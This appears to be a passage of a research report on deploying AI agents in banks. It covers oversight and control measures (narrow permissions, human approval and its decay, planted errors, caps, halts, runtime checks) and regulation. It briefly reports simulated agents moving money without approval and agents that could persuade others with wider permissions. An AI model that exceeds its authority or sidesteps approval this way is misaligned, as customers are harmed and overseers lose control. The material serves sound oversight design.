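Claims about how fast errors spread through banks are often not based on measurements. Deloitte writes that autonomy without coordination amplifies inconsistency "at machine speed", and describes conflicting agents acting before anyone can intervene. In an opinion article, *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) argues that problems can compound if an agent keeps acting within a bank's systems. Both claims are plausible, since software can copy a record in well under a second. But many banks update some systems only overnight, and a person may still have to approve the next step.

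The existing measurements cover separate parts of the path from an agent's first false entry to a refusal at another bank, and none gives the total time. Zopa took at most three days from opening an account to closing it, and the customer waited about ten months for a ruling in his favour. The UK's consent decisions took 2.8 days on average. In Vaid's networks, cheating nearly tripled in three rounds, but a round is a turn of work and has no fixed length in hours.

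A bank could measure how much of that time passes inside the bank. In a test copy of its systems, it could falsely flag an invented customer as suspicious, then record when each of the other systems reads the flag and what each agent does next. It could then delete the original flag and measure how long copies of it remain.

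## Checks before, during and after an agent acts

The most dependable check a bank has on an agent is to withhold tools, since an agent can't freeze an account without a tool for doing so. But the bank has to allow some actions for the agent to be useful, so it also needs other ways to prevent, limit and reverse mistakes.

### Narrow permissions

Suppose the agent that investigates the roofer's £1,800 payment can hold a single payment of up to £5,000, but has no tool for freezing an account. Its login gives it access only to the file of the customer in the alert and expires when the case closes. Hsu and colleagues include limits like these in a catalogue of 55 controls, along with dual control, which requires a second person or system to authorise a sensitive action.

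Software has to enforce such limits, because agents in the Bank-World simulation sometimes moved money without approval when only a written policy required them to wait. A bank may also be wrong about what its software allows. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose login can change records even though the policy specifies read-only access. A bank can find such gaps by trying forbidden actions with the agent's login in a test system.

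Narrow permissions don't improve an agent's judgement. The agent could still hold the roofer's payment for no good reason, or persuade an analyst or a second agent with wider permissions to freeze the account.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Banks often require a person to approve agent actions they consider risky. Approval helps only if that person notices the agent's mistakes, which is harder when the agent is usually right. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* relays a warning that reviewers who find nothing wrong day after day stop paying attention, even if a single missed error would cost the bank a great deal.

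No bank appears to have published how often its analysts catch an agent's rare mistakes. The nearest large experiment with bank staff suggests that staff may accept bad advice and reject good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, half from banking and half from human resources. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a loan or a job. Some received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a model that used both.

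Participants followed the two models equally often, even though the researchers had told them that the second could lead them to discriminate. They didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study for the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports more encouraging results from a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where bankers had the final say over AI investment advice. The results suggest that the bankers didn't override the advice inefficiently.

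Reviewers may not question an AI's recommendations unless their bank encourages them to. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which people acting as lending officers often chose not to learn why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. In a field experiment reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI's advice.

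Human reviewers also check cases better when the screen shows them the relevant evidence. US courts can rule in favour of a debt collector by default if the debtor doesn't respond, but staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 such rulings in Los Angeles, where court attorneys spend about four minutes checking over a dozen requirements in each case. They found that 4% of the claims should have failed outright and that 10% called for a smaller award. They then tested an AI assistant with 66 law students. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and highlighted the supporting passage in the court papers. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it.

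A bank could design its approval screen the same way, linking each of the agent's claims to the original document. But the links can't lead an analyst to a document the agent never opened, such as the branch's note about the café owner's market stall.

Studies outside finance give a rougher idea of how often people miss errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 assessments (about 7%) and corrected their own mistake because of the advice in 29. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervised agents that operated a computer. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the first task, five of ten at the second and ten of twelve at the third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely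 to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.

Fraud analysts may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found stronger evidence used online workers with no stake in the outcome. However, analysts with case quotas also have a reason to hurry, which could lead them to over-rely on the AI.

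Even careful reviewers may relax over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed computer code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

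*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an agent that could depart from a fraud model's result and explain why. Its coherent explanations created misplaced confidence but weren't evidence of better judgement.

Manual reviews can also catch problems they weren't designed to catch. In a hypothetical case from Deloitte's *AI Operating Models in Banking*, a compliance review routinely catches faulty data from an outside supplier. When the bank replaces the whole process with an agent, it leaves out the review and discovers much later that the faulty data has been affecting decisions.

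### How to tell whether approval is real

Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit proposals, how often they reject them, and how many planted errors they catch.

Very short approval times are a clear warning that analysts may not be reading the files. An analyst who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has at most 72 seconds for each, which isn't enough to read a customer's file. Long times are harder to interpret. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the work sat in a queue, even as comments became rarer. A bank should therefore measure review time from when the analyst opens the case, and record which documents the analyst looks at.

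Edit and rejection rates are ambiguous too. If an analyst rejects only 1% of recommendations, the agent may be excellent or the analyst may not be reading them.

A bank can estimate how often analysts catch the agent's mistakes by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to their queue and having software stop any they approve from taking effect. Suppose it plants 50 among 5,000 real recommendations in a month, and analysts catch 30, or 60%. If the agent is wrong in 2% of the real cases, analysts would at that rate catch about 60 of its 100 mistakes and approve the other 40. With only 50 tests, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

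The planted errors need to resemble real ones. An analyst who spots an impossible date may still not notice that a draft leaves out the market stall. Planting errors probably also keeps analysts more alert, because they know there are errors to find. Hsu and colleagues warn that the measurements need calibration and that banks could misuse them to punish staff. With five planted errors per analyst, for instance, a poor monthly score could easily be due to chance.

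Analysts also need to be free to override the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't harm their careers when managers measure throughput.

Approval requests can fail as a check when they are too frequent or unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make the effect of the action clear. A bank's request should therefore state the effect plainly, such as "stop all payments from this account, including tomorrow's rent", instead of showing a line of code.

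Some banks may use a second AI model to review an agent's work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial summaries that contained planted errors. When it could look up only one line of the original accounts, it caught about a third of the errors. Checking every line would have taken nine lookups. A second model that reads only the first agent's summary has even less chance of finding a mistake.

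### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile, in which a bank defines what a particular agent may do and records evidence that it stays within those limits. The proposal dates from September 2026 and has no field results yet. In one example, an agent operates at level T2, where a person approves every material action, and handles money-laundering alerts on retail accounts.

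| Part of the profile | Retail alert-handling example |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read case data and transaction histories, look up policy, draft a narrative, recommend an outcome |
| Prohibited actions | File a report, close or decide a case, freeze an account, contact a customer or third party, share customer data outside the case |
| Controls | An analyst's approval before any outcome, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence |
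| Minimum conditions | No attempt to decide a case, file a report or contact a customer; no invented facts in a narrative; reliable recognition of cases outside its scope; proper handling of customer data |
| Outside the claim | Trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies, other countries |
| What voids the claim | One month passing, or an earlier material change to the model, tools, types of crime covered or controls |

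An agent has to meet every minimum condition, however good its average performance. Even the best set-up that Torres and colleagues tested would probably fail the condition on invented facts.

The profile can be based on three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings. At Level 2, the bank runs tests on the agent, and at Level 3 a qualified independent assessor runs them. Because Level 1 involves no testing, a Level 1 profile is mainly useful as an inventory of the bank's agents and what the bank believes they can do.

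The expiry rule exists because agents change. If the supplier updates the model, the bank has to suspend the profile and retest the agent, even if the month isn't over. This could burden a bank with hundreds of agents, but the changed decisions in Han's tests suggest it is worthwhile.

An agent could satisfy the example profile and still harm the café owner. It could write a narrative that has no invented facts but leaves out the market stall, then recommend a report that an analyst approves. The profile doesn't cover fairness either, so an agent that recommends more reports on one ethnic group could meet every condition in the table. Because a profile describes the agent only at the time of testing, the bank has to keep monitoring the agent afterwards.

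### Gradual release

A bank can limit the damage from a new version of an agent by giving it a small, random share of the work. Suppose the bank handles 2,000 fraud alerts a day and gives the new version 1% of them. Staff can check all 20 of its decisions and compare them with the old version's decisions on the same day. If both versions block more accounts than usual, fraud has probably risen, but if only the new one does, the update is probably the cause.

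Gradual release is good at finding common faults. But if an error affects one case in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That takes 150 days at 20 cases a day, or 15 days at 200 a day, when the new version handles 10% of the alerts. Staff also have to recognise the error when it appears. A bank in a hurry will probably expand the release long before then, and rare errors will reach customers.

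### Volume caps

A volume cap limits the harm a faulty agent can do, but it also slows down an agent that is working properly. Suppose an agent normally freezes 20 accounts an hour and the bank sets a cap of 50. If a faulty update makes the agent try to freeze the accounts of 600 innocent customers in an hour, the cap prevents 550 of those freezes. But if criminals take over 600 accounts in an hour and the agent correctly tries to freeze them all, the same cap leaves 550 of them unfrozen at the end of that hour.

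| Safeguard | Innocent customers frozen by 7 a.m. after the faulty update | Hijacked accounts still open after one hour of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,200 | 0 |
| Cap of 50 an hour | 350 | 550 |
| Automatic halt once the agent reaches 50 | 50 | 550 |

If each hijacked account left open costs £2,000, the cap costs £1.1 million in that hour of the attack. On the night of the faulty update, it spares 3,850 innocent customers a wrongful freeze. If attacks and faulty updates were equally common, the cap would be worthwhile only if a wrongful freeze cost a customer more than about £290 on average.

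The bank can do better by alerting an analyst when the agent reaches the cap. The analyst could phone ten of the customers in the queue and ask whether they made the suspicious payments. If nearly all say yes, the agent is faulty and the analyst switches it off. If nearly all say no, the attack is real and the analyst raises the cap. If this takes 20 minutes, 150 hijacked accounts will be waiting for a freeze by then, so the worst-case loss is £300,000 instead of £1.1 million. Holding suspicious payments in the meantime would reduce the loss further and only slightly inconvenience innocent customers.

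Capping credit refusals or suspicious activity reports does less harm than capping account blocks, because US deadlines for credit decisions and these reports usually allow about a month. If an agent suddenly produces five times as many refusals or reports as usual, the bank can hold the extra ones until the next morning with little harm, unless a deadline is close.

A cap doesn't catch a fault that stays below it. Suppose an agent normally freezes 20 accounts an hour and has a cap of 50. If a fault makes it wrongly freeze another 25 an hour, the total is only 45, so it freezes the accounts of 600 innocent customers a day without reaching the cap. The cap also needs to cover all of a bank's agents together, because 40 agents with a cap of 50 each could still freeze 2,000 accounts an hour.

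### Comparison with normal counts

Comparing daily totals with their usual range would catch that fault. The agent normally freezes about 480 accounts a day, and the extra 600 would more than double the total. A sudden drop can also indicate a fault. If Commonwealth Bank had separately tracked the threshold reports from its deposit machines, it would probably have noticed within days that the reports had stopped.

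Checking the daily total of account freezes does not reveal smaller errors. If the total usually varies between 400 and 560, an agent can wrongly freeze another 40 customers' accounts a day, or 1,200 a month, without pushing the total outside that range. The total also stays the same if an agent freezes one innocent customer's account for each criminal's account it misses.

Counting decisions by group can reveal some of these errors. Suppose a lender normally refuses 400 of its 1,000 daily applicants, including four of the ten who are newly self-employed. If an agent misreads the employment rule and refuses all ten, the total rises only to 406. But at the group's usual refusal rate of 40%, the chance of ten refusals out of ten is about one in 10,000, which is a good reason to look at the files.

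A bank can't watch every possible group this closely. If it checks 500 groups each day and raises an alarm for any result that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 checks, it will get a false alarm about every second day. It also has to think of the right groups beforehand. To find errors that don't show up in any count, it still needs staff to review a random sample of files, working from the original documents.

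### Automatic halts

If an agent stops partway through its cases and nobody has planned what happens next, customers whose payments it has already held may wait indefinitely. A safe halt would stop new holds, pass existing ones to named staff and still allow held payments to be released. Hsu and colleagues recommend that banks test how a highly autonomous agent fails, including whether it can limit damage, preserve important data and roll back changes.

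The bank also needs a way to mark the halted agent's existing entries as unreliable. Otherwise, a credit agent could refuse a loan the next morning because of a suspicion the halted agent recorded overnight.

### Singapore's SAFR framework

Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) is a framework that would check an agent's decisions before they are carried out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it with financial and technology companies on 3 July 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components: one confirms the agent's identity, another stores the bank's rules, a third compares each proposed action with those rules, and the fourth is a log that makes tampering evident.

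The comparison has four possible outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. With the roofer's payment, for example, a bank could let its agent hold the £1,800 automatically but escalate any request to freeze the whole account.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Rajah & Tann Asia lists uses in payments, wealth management and client engagement, which provide little evidence about blocking accounts, refusing credit or reporting customers. A check of this kind can stop an agent from exceeding its authority, but it is less likely to stop an authorised action based on false information, because that action would comply with the bank's rules.

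### Reversing a wrong action

Restoring the right value in a database is only part of a correction. In *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, reviewers check whether the wrong fields are correct again, whether the agent explained the error to the user before fixing it, and whether the user agreed to the fix. They also check whether the user got what they originally asked for, and whether the agent described its work truthfully and changed anything else without permission. A bank could ask most of the same questions when its own staff make the correction.

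After lifting an account block in every system, staff should try a small payment to confirm that the account works. They should also retry payments that failed during the block, if the customer still wants them, and remove any fraud marker the bank filed with other institutions. If the customer missed a loan payment because of the block, the bank can ask the lender to correct the record of late payment, but it can't undo an eviction caused by the block.

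To reverse a wrongful credit refusal, the lender first has to correct the input. In the electrician's case, that means replacing an income of zero with the figure from her tax return. Running the agent again on the corrected file may not be enough, because it could misread the employment rule again. A person should make the new decision from the original documents. The lender should then contact the applicant, who has no reason to expect a different answer. If she has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, a late approval is worth much less to her.

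Some lenders routinely let staff reverse refusals. *The value of Man in AI and Man* describes a small-business lender that let an AI decide alone from 2021 until mid-2023, then allowed loan officers to override its rejections. It made the change partly to reach clients for whom information outside the usual data may matter more. This would help applicants like the electrician, as long as the loan officer knows the refusal deserves a second look.

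A bank can amend a wrong suspicious activity report but can't withdraw it, so it can fully correct only its own records. In the café owner's case, staff have to correct the customer risk record, the copies in the fraud and credit systems, and any case notes that other agents read. They should start with the original entry, because if they correct a copy first, the next overnight update may restore the error.

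The bank then has to revisit every decision that relied on the false suspicion, such as a refused loan, a second regulatory report or a referral to close the account. An agent can help search for them, but a person should check the results because the same agent may have made the original mistake.

### Finding everyone affected

A bank usually discovers a fault through one customer and then has to find the others affected. Suppose a lender has refused 4,300 applicants and learns that an agent recorded a missing page of a tax return as zero income. The error affected 300 applicants. If the lender's log includes each applicant's recorded income and the documents the agent opened, staff can search for the pattern and review about 300 files. At 20 minutes each, that takes 100 hours. Without the log, they would have to reread all 4,300 files, which would take more than 1,400 hours.

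For each decision, the log needs to show the time, the version of the model and instructions, the data and documents the agent used, the results its tools returned, and the name of anyone who approved the action. It should also show which other systems received the result. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and the bank has to keep it long enough to trace old errors. Wells Fargo's loan-modification errors, for example, went back seven years.

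Some errors are hard to find even with a good log. In the café owner's case, the agent didn't open a note, so a list of opened files would not show the mistake. The bank would have to compare that list with all the files available at the time, then look for other customers whose branch notes the agent had skipped.

Deloitte recommends measuring how quickly a bank can identify, contain and remedy an error, and whether it can reconstruct a recent decision within a set time. A bank could practise both by picking an old decision at random and asking staff to explain it using only the log.

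### Appeals

Appeals can reveal faults that a bank's own checks miss. According to *Look before you leap*, an article from the lenders' trade association CCTA, UK data protection law requires firms to tell customers when they use automated decision-making and to give them a clear way to challenge a decision and involve a person. The person handling the appeal should look at the original documents, not just the agent's summary.

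Customers are good at spotting wrong data but worse at spotting faulty reasoning. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. Another saw the facts that had mattered most and the exact rule behind the decision.

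| Fault behind a wrongful refusal | Challenged by people who saw the available data | Challenged by people who saw the key facts and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 92% |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | 59% |
| An important fact ignored | 51% | 31% |

People who saw the rule were slightly more confident that they could challenge a decision, although they did worse overall. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. A lender that wants useful appeals should therefore show applicants the information it had about them, including facts that didn't affect the decision.

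The participants earned money for correct answers and could challenge a decision with one click. Real applicants have to write to the bank and wait, so a much smaller share will appeal. If only a fifth of the 300 wrongly refused applicants appeal, the lender hears from 60. It should treat those appeals as a sign that something is wrong and look for the other 240 itself. Appeals don't help with suspicious activity reports, because customers don't know when one is filed about them.

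### Compensation

A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes a consumer survey for an FCA review of AI in retail finance. In the survey, 32% said protection if something goes wrong was important in deciding whether they would use AI. That was the most common answer, just ahead of evidence that the AI is accurate and reliable (30%).

A bank can pay compensation without making every customer prove a loss. If a faulty agent froze 350 accounts overnight, an automatic payment of £50 each would cost £17,500. Customers who lost more, for example through a late-rent fee, could claim the difference. If the bank required proof from everyone, more people would get nothing, as happened to the young ticket seller whom Zopa wrongly marked as a fraudster.

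The loss from a wrongful refusal depends on what the applicant did next. If the electrician borrowed $15,000 elsewhere at 14% instead of 9%, she would pay up to $750 more in interest in the first year. If she gave up on the van, she may have lost far more in missed work, but the amount would be hard to establish.

Customers are hardest to compensate when a bank has wrongly reported them. The bank can compensate them for a frozen account or refused loan that resulted from the same error, but it can't offer compensation for the suspicious activity report itself without revealing that it filed one.

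## What incident records and regulators' risk analyses show

A search of news reports and AI incident records up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case in which a bank's own AI agent wrongly blocked accounts, refused credit or filed regulatory reports in bulk. The search did not cover every enforcement action or database entry, so it may have missed a case. Regulators' analyses of what agents might do in banks rely mainly on surveys, consultations and judgement rather than documented failures.

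### The closest incidents on record

Confirming such a case would require evidence that the bank ran the system, that the system was an agent and not a scoring model or fixed rule, and that its decision was wrong. OECD's *Bank AI System Error Locks Customer Account, Triggers Public Backlash in Taiwan* (2025) describes the nearest match, in which a bank's detection system froze a customer's account without a valid reason. One headline describes a man who urgently tried to withdraw 10,000 (presumably New Taiwan dollars, a little over US$300) and waited a week for the bank to unfreeze his account. Another describes a customer who took revenge by splitting a withdrawal at the counter into 50 transactions.

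Nothing in the entry suggests that an agent investigated the account. The OECD's monitor classifies incidents from press articles. Its note on one of these articles refers to "AI or algorithmic detection", so the system may have been quite simple.

In the United States, Community Bank disclosed that an employee had uploaded customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unauthorised AI application (OECD's *Community Bank Data Breach Caused by Unauthorized AI Application* (2026)). The harm came from the employee's choice of software, and the application made no decisions about customers. CBS News describes agents inside accounts at large US banks, but those agents belonged to customers.

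The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026) and another 148 between May and July (AI Incident Database, 2026). The database groups five of the later incidents under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, which it summarises as disputes over price-setting, job-applicant scoring, layoffs and rents. In a later incident outside that category, an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who had no right to see it.

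### Which errors banks must report

No general rule in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires a bank to report every wrong decision by an AI agent. Several broader duties might apply, depending on how many customers the error affects and what kind of failure caused it.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer-security incident rule | Harm to a system or its data that materially disrupts services for a material portion of customers, among other triggers | The bank's main federal regulator | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened |
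| UK notification rules | A matter that could affect the bank's ability to provide adequate services and cause serious detriment to a customer, among other triggers | The FCA | Immediately |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major incident in the bank's information systems | The national financial supervisor | Four hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
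| EU AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | A serious incident involving a high-risk system, including a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | The national market surveillance authority | Generally 15 days |

*Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) describes the US rule as a duty to report serious breaches. The rule doesn't require an attacker, so it can also cover a failed software update that cuts customers off.

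Suppose an agent wrongly freezes the accounts of 5,000 of a bank's 10 million customers for a week. A US bank could reasonably decide that 0.05% of its customers is not a material portion. A UK bank would find it harder to justify not reporting the error, because the UK test includes serious detriment to even one customer. However, the bank must also judge whether the error affects its ability to provide adequate services.

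Under DORA, the freeze would fall far short of the customer threshold of more than 100,000 customers or 10% of those who use the service. But an incident that affects critical services can also count as major if it passes two other thresholds, such as lasting more than 24 hours and costing the bank more than €100,000. Paying each of the 5,000 customers €50 would cost €250,000. The bank might still argue that there was no incident in its information systems, because the agent used its own permissions and every system worked. The AI Act wouldn't settle the matter, since fraud detection falls outside its high-risk category.

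A wrongful credit refusal is even less likely to trigger a report under the operational rules, because the lender's systems all stay available and its data may be intact, even if an agent refuses 300 creditworthy applicants.

### Why an error may never become public

Banks generally notify supervisors of incidents in confidence, and US law keeps examiners' findings confidential. Community Bank's case became public because US law requires companies to notify people whose personal data they expose. If an agent froze 5,000 accounts by mistake, no similar law would require the bank to tell the press or unaffected customers.

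Customers may complain publicly, but they usually can't tell whether a rule, a scoring model, an agent or an employee made the decision. The bank may not know either if it keeps poor logs. Customers whom a bank wrongly reports to the authorities don't know they have been reported.

Enforcement actions can reveal the cause of an error, but they come late. Regulators penalized Bank of America over its fraud filter about 22 months after the bank switched it on, and the order against Equifax came about 34 months after the coding error. With similar delays, an error made by an agent in mid-2026 would first appear in a public order in 2028 or 2029.

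For these reasons, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that agents are safe. Suppose agents at ten banks had each made one serious error in 2026, and each error independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, along with its cause, by December. The chance that none would have become public in this way is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Few banks let agents act alone on customers' accounts, so there are also fewer errors to find.

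### The Mills Review

The most detailed official study of AI in retail finance is *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the board of the UK's FCA commissioned from Sheldon Mills, a departing FCA official. The review drew on 140 written submissions, a consumer survey, focus groups, and meetings and roundtables with firms, academics and consumer groups.

Evidence from public consultations is useful for learning what firms plan and what consumers want. It is less useful for estimating how often agents make mistakes, because firms have little reason to volunteer their failures.

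Mills describes five roles for the person working with AI. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts alongside it, and a consultant receives its recommendations but decides alone. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, which resembles level T2. An observer watches the results while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits, as at T4. Mills expects many firms to move well towards the observer end of this range by 2030, but few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous.

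The review concludes that the UK's regulatory framework remains sound. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whatever technology they use, and its Senior Managers Regime makes a named executive accountable for each important area of a firm. No firm argued for changing that accountability, but many were working out how to comply with it as they automate more.

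That agreement offers limited reassurance. Firms have an interest in keeping rules they already know how to follow, and the review predicts that accountability will become harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on suppliers. Its third recommendation is therefore to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules. The FCA's board and executive decide whether to follow this recommendation.

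### The Bank of England and the Treasury Committee

In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as credit underwriting. One reason, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), was that firms judged such systems too hard to interpret and predict, so the risks of using them in important work exceeded the gains.

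The committee expected those risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, because firms intended to use more advanced AI and their view of its costs could change as it improved. It assessed the evidence on banks' and insurers' own use of AI, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. It also asked the Bank and the FCA to do further work on agents in payments and financial markets. That work might cover wrongful payment holds, but it probably won't cover credit refusals or suspicious activity reports.

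In payments, the committee worries that a bank might deploy agents because they save it money, even if they increase fraud elsewhere. Economists call such a cost to others a negative externality. A wrongful freeze is similar, since the bank saves money on investigation while the customer misses a rent payment.

Three months later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, sounded more urgent. In her speech *Agents of change* on 29 June, she said the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. Progress that spring in finding security flaws had surprised the Bank, and Breeden suggested that the pace might now be faster still. These measurements cover software tasks, so they are a better guide to how soon banks will want to use agents than to how accurately an agent will read a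 customer's file.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee had already argued in its January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, that a "wait-and-see" approach by the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It called for stress tests based on AI-related shocks. It also wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they are responsible for.

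The Financial Policy Committee described the same policy more favourably in March. It said the Bank and the FCA were proactively promoting responsible adoption, and it supported their efforts to keep existing regulation flexible and focused on outcomes. The two committees disagree more about when to act than about the danger. The Financial Policy Committee wanted better monitoring to show whether extra safeguards were needed, while the MPs feared that the evidence would come from customers being harmed.

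### Harm to customers and harm to the financial system

The Bank's finding that AI doesn't yet present systemic risk does not rule out harm to individual customers, such as a frozen account. A risk is systemic when it threatens the ability of banks and markets to keep working. An agent could wrongly refuse thousands of loans without coming near that threshold, and the lender's capital might not change at all.

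The two kinds of harm also need different evidence. A regulator can assess harm to customers by reopening a random sample of one bank's files. To assess harm to the financial system, it has to know which banks depend on the same model or supplier, and how they would all behave if that model or supplier failed.

Some harm to individuals is visible only across several firms, such as when many lenders refuse the same creditworthy applicants. Mills recommends that the FCA use its own AI tools to look for such patterns, and calls this an agentic supervisory model. Such a tool could find applicants whom every lender has refused, if lenders supplied records the regulator could match.

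Harm to customers can also become a problem for the banking system. No bank failed during Thailand's account freezes, but cash withdrawals rose, which suggests that people may move their money when they see others lose access to theirs.

### US guidance on models and agents

For 15 years, US banks used guidance known as SR 11-7 to check the models behind their decisions. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering.

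Model risk management is a bank's system for catching faulty or misused models. Under SR 26-2, experts independent enough to be objective should challenge a model's design. A bank normally validates the model before first use, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and keeps monitoring it.

SR 26-2 excludes simple fixed rules, and a footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the roofer's payment had gone through a US bank, the guidance would therefore cover the scoring model that flagged it, but not the agent that read the file and chose whether to hold the money.

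The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. FNBO is just above that threshold, so the guidance is relevant to its scoring models, although it doesn't cover the bank's compliance agents.

The exclusion has a limited effect because SR 26-2 isn't binding even on the models it covers. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Laws on credit notices, disputed payments and suspicious activity reports still apply.

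In its bulletin on the guidance, the OCC (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six unnamed people, that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

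The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which uses the US government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider what would happen if a system failed, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

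This is close to Hsu and colleagues' approach. The framework also lists reversibility as a relevant factor, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It suggests that banks monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and test how they would suspend an agent and compensate customers.

But the framework describes what a bank "may" do. Morrison Foerster stresses that it creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. Skipping every suggested test would break no rule, though the bank's examiner would probably ask harder questions.

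The OCC supervises national banks and federal savings associations, while state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, usually alongside a federal regulator. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September for examiners to use if they choose.

### The EU AI Act

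The EU's AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. AI that blocks accounts or reports suspected money laundering isn't on the high-risk list either.

A lender that uses a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, tell applicants about it and assess its effect on fundamental rights. Applicants can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. If the lender built the system itself, it also has the developer's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and testing for accuracy.

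These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on data protection and consumer credit law.

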